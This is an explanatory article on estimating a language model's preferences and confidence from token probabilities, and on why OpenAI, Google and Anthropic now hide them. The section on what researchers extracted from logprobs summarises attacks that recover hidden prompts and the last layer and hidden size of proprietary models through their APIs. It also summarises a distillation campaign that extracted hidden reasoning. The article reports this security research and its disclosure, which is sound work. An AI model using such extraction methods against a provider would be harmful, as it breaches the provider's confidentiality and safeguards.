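# Measuring a language model's preferences when its token probabilities are hidden

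## What do token probabilities say about what a model prefers?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, such as a user's question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way.

People who test language models often want to know how strongly a model prefers one task over another, or how likely its answer to an exam question is to be right. For years, evaluators took both figures from the model's own token probabilities. Most leading companies now hide these probabilities, so evaluators have to estimate them from outside. Whether an estimate is any good depends on what the probabilities are and what they measure.

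### From scores to words

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and only the differences between them matter. A formula known as softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that users can often change. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution, and a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles the difference between the scaled logits to 4, which raises the ratio to about 55. As T approaches zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit.

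A second common setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities and draws from that set. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after finding that text drawn from the full distribution tended to become incoherent, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up to a sizeable chance of drawing a bad one. Both settings leave the logits unchanged but affect the results an evaluator gets by counting answers. For example, if one option has a probability of 0.81 and another 0.11, a top-p of 0.8 keeps only the first, so the other never appears.

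Programs query a hosted model through an API (application programming interface). APIs that reveal token probabilities return them as logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities at temperature 1. A logprob of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means an even chance, and −4.6 means one chance in a hundred. These APIs nearly always return logprobs for only a few tokens at each position. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed several services and found that those returning logprobs gave only the 5 to 20 highest at each position, called the top-k logprobs. If a token is missing from the list, the evaluator learns only that its logprob is no higher than the lowest one shown.

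Longer texts need one more step. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Adding up the logprobs gives the logarithm of this number. Long answers therefore score low simply because they are long. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common correction, which is to take the nth root of the probability, where n is the number of tokens. Here that gives 0.71. The correction doesn't account for paraphrases. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to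 a history question, but the answer's probability is split between them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by listing the possible answers in the prompt under letters, so that each answer corresponds to a single token.

### Reading a forced choice

The same method works for preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models two outcomes labelled A and B and told them to reply with only the letter of the one they would prefer. This kind of prompt is called a forced choice.

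Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it would rather (A) debug code or (B) write a poem. At the first token of the answer, the logit for "A" is 2.0 and the logit for "B" is 0. "A" gets a probability of 0.81, "B" gets 0.11, and the remaining 0.08 goes to other tokens, such as the first word of a refusal or of a sentence like "I would enjoy either". The evaluator ignores the other tokens and rescales the probabilities of the two letters to sum to one, which gives 0.81 / 0.92 = 0.88 for debugging and 0.12 for the poem. Applying softmax to the two logits alone gives the same result.

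Rescaling is harmless when the answer letters hold most of the probability, but misleading when they hold little. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report the share that falls on the permitted answers as a separate test. This share can drop sharply. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained one small model further on a corpus called ChemPile, and the share on the four answer letters fell from 0.857 to 0.123 because the model had begun to open its answers with ordinary prose. They recovered a usable reading by having the model complete the phrase "The best course of action is option".

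The evaluator then swaps the options, so that the poem is A and debugging is B. The logits for "A" and "B" are now 0.4 and 0, so the model picks the poem with probability 0.60 and debugging with probability 0.40. Averaging the two orders gives debugging a choice probability of (0.88 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.64.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.40 comes from position bias, the tendency to pick an option for its place or label rather than its content. Here the bias is large enough to reverse the result. "A" is the more likely letter in both orders, so an evaluator who used only one order would have reported either a strong preference for debugging or a mild one for poetry.

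The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) treats each logit as the sum of a part that belongs to the option and a part that belongs to its position. In the first order, both parts favor debugging, and it leads by 2.0. In the second, position favors the other option, and debugging trails by 0.4. Under this model, debugging's lead due to content is 0.8 and the lead due to coming first is 1.2. Applying softmax to the 0.8 lead gives debugging a probability of 0.69, a little above the plain average of 0.64. Averaging logprobs cancels an additive position bias exactly, while averaging probabilities does not, though the additive model is itself an approximation. The plain average is useful in practice because an evaluator who sees only letters can estimate it by counting them.

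With more than two options, evaluators rotate the list until each option has appeared in every position. Minder and colleagues had little choice but to do this, because their small models picked the first letter about 95% of the time, whichever option it stood for, and neither worked examples in the prompt nor step-by-step reasoning fixed this. Under each of the four rotations, they read the logprob of each letter, counting its spellings with and without a leading space. They then took the option with the highest total across rotations.

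Most models are less biased than that. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social judgement with two options in random order, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. But a model's total can be nearly even when many of its individual choices change with the order of the options, if some favor the first position and others the second. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) checked each pair individually, using choices between short-term and long-term rewards. For several model families, when the question set a time horizon of one to five years, the choice stayed the same after a swap less than half the time.

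*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traced the bias mainly to the option letters and only partly to the order of the options. The model starts out giving "A" or some other letter a higher probability, regardless of the option's content. A plain swap averages out both effects but does not separate them, because "A" always comes first.

Researchers disagree about what a flip means. The study of temporal preferences treats a choice that changes with order or labels as a response to surface form, not a preference. Mazeika and colleagues take it as a sign of indifference. In their view, a model that must pick a letter but has no favourite falls back on a default, which is "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As evidence, they report that a fitted scale of the model's preferences predicted unseen choices better when they averaged over both orders. But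 averaging would improve the fit just as well if the model had real preferences and the bias obscured them. In the debugging example, the content gives debugging a lead of 0.8, but at a temperature near zero the model would answer "A" in both orders. The average would be exactly 0.50, and the evaluator would record indifference despite that lead.

### Three things called a preference

The forced choice produces a number between 0 and 1, and evaluations use the word "preference" for at least three different things that number might represent.

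In one sense, a model's "preference" is the probability it assigns to an output. Linguists use this sense when they compare the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a phrase. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) scores expressions like "bread and butter" in both orders, token by token, and converts the difference in scores into a probability. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) does much the same with two modifiers and a noun, subtracting the log probability of the swapped order from that of the usual one. A model that "prefers" one order in this sense assigns it a higher probability as text, which doesn't require the model to want anything.

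A token probability can also express a model's confidence that an answer is right. This differs from the other readings because the answer can be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer, then showed them the proposal, asked whether it was true or false, and read off the probability of "True". In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, GPT-4o had to judge whether an article about Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer a question about her work with Charles Babbage. The article covered the question only in part, but GPT-4o replied "True" with a probability of 99.59%, which measures how firmly it settled on that word.

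The most demanding sense of "preference" is a stable ranking of outcomes, which is what people usually mean when they ask about an AI system's values. Mazeika and colleagues require that the model can compare any two outcomes and that its choices are transitive, so if it chooses debugging over a poem and a poem over an essay, it should choose debugging over an essay. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can represent preferences that meet both requirements.

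Buchanan and Foster connect logits directly to such numbers. Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to adding T times a random draw from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. Economists have long modelled human choice the same way, as a fixed utility plus noise, but they must infer a person's utility from choices, whereas a language model's can be read from its logits. This correspondence holds for any logits, even those of a model with no consistent preferences, so Buchanan and Foster tested for consistency separately by having models choose between investments. The models' rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences could shift when an option moved to another place in the list, or when a third, plainly worse investment was added to two unchanged ones. A choice probability of 0.64 from one pair of prompts is therefore weak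 evidence of a ranking, and even weaker evidence of how much the model favours debugging.

### Calibration and AUROC

When answers can be right or wrong, evaluators can score a model's confidence as well as its answers. One way is to check calibration. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, evaluators sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin.

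AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often that bet wins. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

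A model can be well calibrated and have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model which always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help find its mistakes, and its AUROC is 0.5 because ties count as half a win. A model that gives 0.99 to its right answers and 0.98 to its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, but is badly calibrated if half its answers are wrong. AUROC is often the fairer test for token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that expected calibration error treats a score as the probability of being correct, which a token score need not be. For example, the 0.36 for the three-token answer above is the probability of that exact wording.

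Neither measure applies to a choice between debugging and poetry, because it has no right answer. An evaluator can only check whether the choice is consistent across other wordings and comparisons, and whether it matches what the model does on real tasks.

### Levels of access

How much of this an evaluator can compute depends on the access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels: black-box access (sending prompts and reading outputs), grey-box access (seeing some internal numbers, including logprobs and logits) and white-box access (seeing everything). For measuring preferences, it helps to split grey-box access in two.

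| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it yields for debugging or poem |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The letter the model wrote | One "A" or "B" per run; a frequency after many runs |
| Text with top-k logprobs | Logprobs of the likeliest tokens at each position the model reached | 0.88 and 0.40 from one query per order, if both letters make the list |
| Scoring of supplied text | Logprobs for every token of a text the evaluator wrote | The same, plus the probability of any full sentence choosing either task |
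| Full weights | All logits and internal activations, and the means to alter the model | All of the above, plus a look at the computation behind the choice |

The word-order studies depend on the step from the second row to the third. A model left to itself might never write the odd version of a phrase, and a list of its top tokens would then give no score for that version.

Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights. For the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they asked the same questions repeatedly and estimated the preferences from the answers, as an economist would with human subjects.

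## Which companies still show token probabilities, and why do others hide them?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide the token probabilities of their strongest models. OpenAI provided these probabilities for years, then withdrew them for models that reason before they answer. Google introduced them for Gemini in 2025 and dropped them one generation later. Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

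### OpenAI

Most current models write hidden reasoning before the answer, and developers control how much with a setting called reasoning effort. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, requires any request with reasoning switched on to leave out logprobs, temperature and top-p. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't switch reasoning off, so they return no logprobs at all. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, and the guide implies but doesn't state that they still accept requests for logprobs when reasoning is off. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, the November 2026 model, but it probably doesn't return logprobs either, because OpenAI has been hiding more of what its models generate.

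OpenAI warns in its API reference page *Create chat completion* that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Developers have worked out many of the details by trial. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user tested four models of the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for up to five candidates at each position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the token they had written, but requesting two or more candidates caused a server error. Another user later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These failures look like bugs, because the API has a separate message for models on which OpenAI forbids logprobs. An evaluator planning to rely on GPT-6 Luna should still test it first.

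Even one logprob per answer is useful. In the choice between debugging (A) and a poem (B), a run that produces "A" comes with a logprob of −0.21, which converts to a probability of 0.81. About one run in nine produces "B", with a logprob of −2.21, or a probability of 0.11. A dozen or so runs will therefore usually give both probabilities exactly, while an evaluator who only counted letters would need hundreds of runs for a good estimate.

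OpenAI will soon shut down the older models that return logprobs without these complications. Its retirement schedule lists 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with GPT-6 Luna as the recommended replacement for both, and 1 April for GPT-5.1. After mid-January, outside researchers will generally be unable to repeat the Ada Lovelace test or any other published measurement of GPT-4o's logprobs.

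OpenAI sells one kind of probability as a separate product. In *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), the company announced that all developers could use the service, which is built with GPT-6 Luna and handles questions with a limited set of answers. Developers can ask it for the probability that a condition is true, have it choose from a list of options, or have it give a score on a rubric. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) gives the limit as 400 questions per request. In *Release* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reported that he asked the service whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals and got back a probability of 0.0.

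Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so OpenAI either rounds this figure or computes it some other way. If an evaluator submitted "You would rather debug code than write a poem" as the condition, the service would return Luna's confidence that the sentence is true, which is different from how often Luna would choose debugging. The service also covers only Luna, the cheapest model in the family.

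### Google and Anthropic

Google added logprobs to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, on 16 July 2025, with up to 20 alternatives for each token. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) demonstrates them by having Gemini 2.5 Flash label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. In the sample output, "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214 (about 97.9%), "Positive" −4.8219 (about 0.8%) and "Negative" −5.6293 (about 0.4%). Dong, who works in Google's developer relations, suggests that companies use the gap between the top two labels to decide which cases a person should check.

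A year later the feature was gone from newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer posting as J_Kvt found that neither Vertex AI nor Google's other developer service returned logprobs for those two models, though the same code still returned them for Gemini 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply, in August 2026, was that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. It gave no reason and did not cover Gemini 4.

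Anthropic had no logprobs to remove, so its changes concern other settings. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (here a sampling setting that keeps only the k most likely tokens). Reasoning is always on in these models. The restriction on sampling also extends beyond them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that contains one of the three settings, even at its default value. Developers who need these settings can keep using the 2023 version if the model accepts them.

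Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and read every logit. People who rent such a model from a hosting company can see logprobs only if the host returns them. Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned logprobs.

| Model | Logprobs | Reasoning and sampling settings |
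|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Reasoning always on; no temperature or top-p |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None with reasoning on; implied but not promised with it off | Reasoning can be off; no temperature or top-p while it is on |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Returned in users' tests with reasoning off, sometimes for the written token only | Temperature accepted in those tests |
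| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, until 14 January 2027 | No hidden reasoning; temperature and top-p available |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, up to 20 alternatives on Vertex AI | |
| Gemini 3.X | None | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None | Reasoning always on; developers must omit temperature, top-p and top-k |
| Open-weight models on one's own hardware | Every logit | Evaluator controls sampling |

### The other controls that have gone

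Without logprobs, an evaluator can still count a model's answers, but the count is only as reliable as the evaluator's control over how the model produces them. Companies have removed several of those controls at the same time as the probabilities or shortly afterward.

Raising the temperature helped evaluators find rare answers. Suppose a model picks the poem once for every thousand times it picks debugging. At a temperature of 2, the gap between the two logits halves, so the odds become their square root, about 1 to 32. An evaluator could count answers at that setting and square the odds to recover the original odds. At a fixed temperature of 1, they would need thousands of runs to see the poem more than a few times.

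Evaluators also need to know the value of any setting they can't change. In the OpenAI forum thread, one user recalled that the API used to reject any value of top-p except 0.98, and suspected that it might now accept other values and ignore them. If top-p is still fixed at 0.98, the model never gives an answer that falls in the last 2% of the distribution, however often the evaluator asks. The user offered no proof, but someone who can neither set top-p nor see the probabilities has no easy way to rule it out. Accepted settings can also differ between models from the same company. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI users compiled a table showing that reasoning models generally take no sampling settings, while GPT-5.2, which doesn't reason by default, takes temperature and top-p.

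Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue, as Minder and colleagues did to get a usable letter. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer tries this or forced tool choice, in which the developer defines a function, such as one that records "A" or "B", and requires the model to call it. Developers can still offer the function, but the model may instead reply that it would enjoy either task. For most customers, Anthropic still supports structured outputs, which restrict the answer to a fixed format. Developers can use these to get a single letter, but only after the model has reasoned.

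Hidden reasoning is now hard to avoid. Evaluators used to ask for a one-letter answer and cap the reply at one token. On Fable 5.2, the hidden reasoning counts toward the cap, so a low cap can end the reply before any answer appears. In Anthropic's tests, an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped the previous model, Fable 5.1, from reasoning, but it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Evaluators who want something close to a first reaction can choose the lowest effort level, though the model may still reason.

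Conversations have also become harder to alter. An evaluator might want to change an early message, keep the rest and see whether a later choice changes. On Fable 5.2, this edit causes an error if the request includes the reasoning that came after the changed message, unless the developer has told the API to discard that reasoning. The reasoning is also tied to the account that produced it, so a second laboratory can replay the visible conversation but not the hidden reasoning. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) lists a similar change among the points in OpenAI's guide to that model. OpenAI's API drops the later reasoning automatically, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

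### What researchers extracted from logprobs

Security research gave companies their first public reason to worry about showing logprobs. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* that the probabilities for the next token reveal a surprising amount about the preceding text. They trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from those probabilities alone, and it recovered 27% of prompts word for word from a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. This was a practical concern because many businesses put confidential instructions in their chatbots' prompts.

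Two papers from March 2024 recovered facts about the models themselves. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers, usually a few thousand long, into a logit for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Because so many logits come from so few numbers, they can't vary independently, and the pattern in them reveals how long the internal list is. This length, called the hidden dimension, is a clue to the model's size, which companies often keep secret. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated it at about 4,096 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using less than $1,000 of queries.

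In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to a mathematical symmetry, for under $20. They confirmed that the models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. The attack did not reveal the rest of each model, where nearly all of the computation happens.

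Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI had let developers use a setting called logit bias to raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens and see the effect in the logprobs. After the change, the returned logprobs ignored the bias, so evaluators could no longer use it to bring a missing option into the short list of top tokens. But OpenAI kept returning logprobs, and Google launched them for Gemini 16 months after the paper. Fear of extraction can explain why companies limited logprobs in 2024, but it doesn't explain well why Google dropped them from Gemini 3.

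### Distillation and the reasons companies give

Neither OpenAI nor Google gave a reason for the removals described above. Google's forum reply included none, and OpenAI's API returns only the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". The companies have, however, explained at length why they hide reasoning. Their main concern is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Companies commonly use distillation internally, but competitors can also use it without permission to copy a model they can reach only through an API.

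In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic objects to distillation on safety grounds as well as over copying, arguing that it lets other developers reproduce a model's abilities without building equally strong safeguards. The company reports early evidence that its new defenses cut the data distillation campaigns collect by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI also connects distillation to safety in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026. Two months earlier, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, it described an effort, first seen in July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The people behind it obtained the reasoning by manipulating the models' interactions, without breaking any encryption.

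OpenAI also has experimental evidence in favor of hiding the exact text of a model's reasoning. According to O'Shei, the company trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. Its internal attacks on the reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that users pay for this reasoning and need it, because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

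Many people infer that companies hide logprobs to make their models harder to copy. This is plausible, because probabilities are good training material. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which popularized the term "distillation", Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small models on the probabilities of large ones and not just on their final answers. When a model chooses between debugging and writing a poem, a copier who sees only the letter "A" learns that the model picked debugging once. With logprobs, the copier also learns that the poem had a probability of 0.11. Evaluators want the same information, and no API setting can give it to them while keeping it from copiers, although a company could give approved evaluators special access.

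The evidence from 2026 is less direct. The campaign OpenAI described targeted reasoning text, and OpenAI's experiment compared two kinds of text. Copying evidently works well enough without logprobs to alarm the companies, so withholding logprobs is at most a partial defense.

OpenAI's rule depends on the mode as well as the model. In users' tests, GPT-5.4 returned logprobs with reasoning off. Its last layer is presumably the same in both modes, so if OpenAI mainly feared that someone would extract that layer, it should hide logprobs in both. The rule fits better with OpenAI wanting to protect what the model produces when it reasons, or with a technical choice about how reasoning models should run.

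DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, supplies some evidence for the technical explanation. According to its 2025 API guide for R1, a reasoning model, requesting logprobs produced an error, and the API accepted temperature and top-p but ignored them. Secrecy can't have been the motive, because DeepSeek had already published R1's weights, so anyone could download the model and compute every probability that the API did not return. DeepSeek may have decided that these settings were not worth supporting for a model that reasons first. OpenAI and Google could have made the same decision for some of their models, with protection against copying as a welcome side effect.

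## Would the hidden probabilities be the right answer if we had them?

Researchers usually test a substitute for logprobs on a model that still shows them, and count the substitute as good if it agrees with the logprobs. This treats the logprobs as the right answer. But a logprob describes the chance of the next token given all the text so far, which is often not what an evaluator wants to know. This mismatch matters most for models that reason before they answer, which now include the strongest models.

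### Many wordings for one answer

A language model assigns probability to strings of text, so different phrasings of the same idea compete with each other. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed how this distorts multiple-choice tests. In one question, the model must choose whether a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. A model with the right idea may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and so little to "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" can score higher. Small changes in wording also matter. As explanations for why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a logprob of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first roughly 55 times as probable.

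Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so the division largely cancels the effect of its rarity. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another.

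Newer models have the same problem. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) replaced only the correct answers in a science test with the paraphrases to which the model gave the highest probability. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 14 points for models with 3 and 8 billion. These gains overstate how much knowledge the original wording had hidden, because only the correct answers were chosen from several wordings. When every option was replaced with its most probable paraphrase, the smallest English model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.5%.

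Janeiro and colleagues trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both had seen the same facts. The English model led by 2.3 points on that test under ordinary scoring, but by only 0.3 under scoring by best wording. Much of an apparent difference between two models can therefore come from how well the test's phrasing suits each one. The researchers found similar effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

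Listing the options under letters avoids most of this competition. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the competition can't change the model's pick if the probability on everything outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the choice between debugging and a poem, "A" had 0.81, "B" had 0.11 and other tokens had 0.08. The gap of 0.70 is larger than 0.08, so debugging is the model's pick regardless. The strength of the preference is less certain. Debugging's share could be anywhere from 0.81, if all of the remaining 0.08 came from replies that would have chosen the poem, to 0.89, if it all came from replies choosing debugging.

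Letters also change what the evaluator measures. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 open-weight models on almost 89,000 multiple-choice questions. They turned each option into a plain statement and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability per token. They also asked the models the questions directly. Accuracy rose slowly with model size on the statements and steeply on the direct questions. Small models often did better on the statements, but large models did much better on the direct questions.

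For preferences, this means the probability of the sentence "I would rather debug code than write a poem" can't substitute for the probability of answering "A" in a forced choice between the two tasks. Someone with every logprob would still have to decide which of these probabilities to use. The forced choice is usually the better measure because it is closer to how people use chatbots.

### First tokens that don't match the answer

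The probabilities of the option letters measure a model's preference only if the most probable letter matches the answer the model gives. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its full reply. They tested six chat models on 414 opinion questions, with the options in ten different orders. The two answers differed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion version.

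Many of the mismatches were refusals. The smaller Llama model declined to answer about half of the opinion questions, but its first-token probabilities could still point to an opinion. Mismatches also affected factual questions. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the same model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens.

A model's response can also start with a letter that isn't its choice. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where a first-token reading counts the article "A" as option A. The paper proposes prefilling as a remedy, but Claude Fable 5.2 no longer allows it.

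Written answers also tend to be more consistent. In Wang and colleagues' tests, they varied less than first-token choices across the ten orders for five of the six models. Refusals may account for part of this, since a model that refuses in every order looks consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a model whose first tokens already matched its text. In that model, the two were about equally robust.

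The larger models in these studies had fewer mismatches, and an instruction to reply with a single letter usually helps. But in a free-form reply, even an extreme first-token probability may reflect only a habit of phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it, an open model from Google, put nearly all its probability on one opening token. When the researchers forced it to start with other likely tokens, it answered correctly almost as often.

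### Probabilities crowded near 0 and 1

Even when the model answers with a single word, the probabilities can be too extreme to take at face value. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models solve maths problems and then judge whether their own answers were correct. They divided the probability of "YES" by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO". Across six combinations of model and test, 68% to 96% of the resulting probabilities were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98.

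The models were much less reliable than that as judges. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but their AUROC was only about 0.70 on both tests. The small differences near 0 and 1 were still informative. On one test, Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.582 when the researchers used only the word "YES" or "NO", and 0.873 when they used the probability behind it. A verdict at 0.999 was more likely to be right than one at 0.99, although neither number was a good estimate of the chance of being right.

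When a company hides logprobs, one of the clearest losses is the ability to distinguish between probabilities very close to 0 or 1. An evaluator counting answers would need thousands of runs to tell 0.99 from 0.999. If a model's probabilities are near 0 or 1 in both orders of a forced choice, averaging them can hide one option's real lead over the other, as also happens at a temperature near zero. Averaging the logprobs preserves more of that lead.

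### Different numbers for the same request

Logprobs also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and found that the logprobs fluctuated around a steady average. Providers process many users' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can affect the result. Successive requests may also run on different chips.

Noise is the easiest fault to fix, because averaging a few requests removes most of it. In tests on open models, Chauvin and colleagues compared averages of ten requests and often detected very small changes to a model, including some made by a single step of further training.

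Larger differences can arise when the model writes something different before its answer. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes repeated runs of one query that asked ChatGPT to grade research from 1* to 4*. One run gave 3* a probability of 90%, and another gave it 82%. The formatting around the score differed slightly between replies, including a few characters before it, and the biggest changes in probability seemed to come when the reply itself varied. In a reasoning model, the text before the answer can differ by thousands of tokens.

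### When the model reasons first

Suppose a model writes a chain of reasoning z in response to a prompt x, and then gives an answer y. The probability of the answer is a sum over every chain the model might have written:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The first factor is the chance of writing that chain, and the second is the chance of giving the answer once the chain is finished. The logprob of the final answer measures only the second factor, and only for the chain the model happened to write.

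Take the choice between debugging and a poem again, this time with a reasoning model. Suppose that 70% of its chains lead to debugging, perhaps because they dwell on being useful, and 30% lead to the poem. Whichever way a chain goes, the model ends it 99% certain. The probability of choosing debugging is then:

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696

No single run shows a probability near 0.70. In 70% of runs, the evaluator sees a 99% probability for debugging, and in the other 30%, a 99% probability for the poem. Someone who ran the prompt once would report an overwhelming preference, with a 30% chance of getting its direction wrong. The exaggeration is even clearer in logits, where one option leads by 4.6 at the end of every run, while the model's overall odds correspond to a lead of 0.83.

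The final logprobs also can't distinguish this model from one that picks debugging almost every time. If 99% of a second model's chains led to debugging, and it was also 99% certain at the end of each one, a typical run of either model would look the same. The evaluator can find the difference only by running the prompt again.

Logprobs would add little to those repeated runs. An evaluator who could see them would average probabilities such as 0.99 and 0.01 instead of counting letters, and would need about 95 runs to match the precision of 100 runs without them. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from which chain of reasoning the model writes, and seeing the answer's logprob doesn't reduce that. Setting the temperature to zero, where a company allows it, wouldn't help either, because the model would follow more or less the same chain each time, and that chain need not lead to the most common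 answer.

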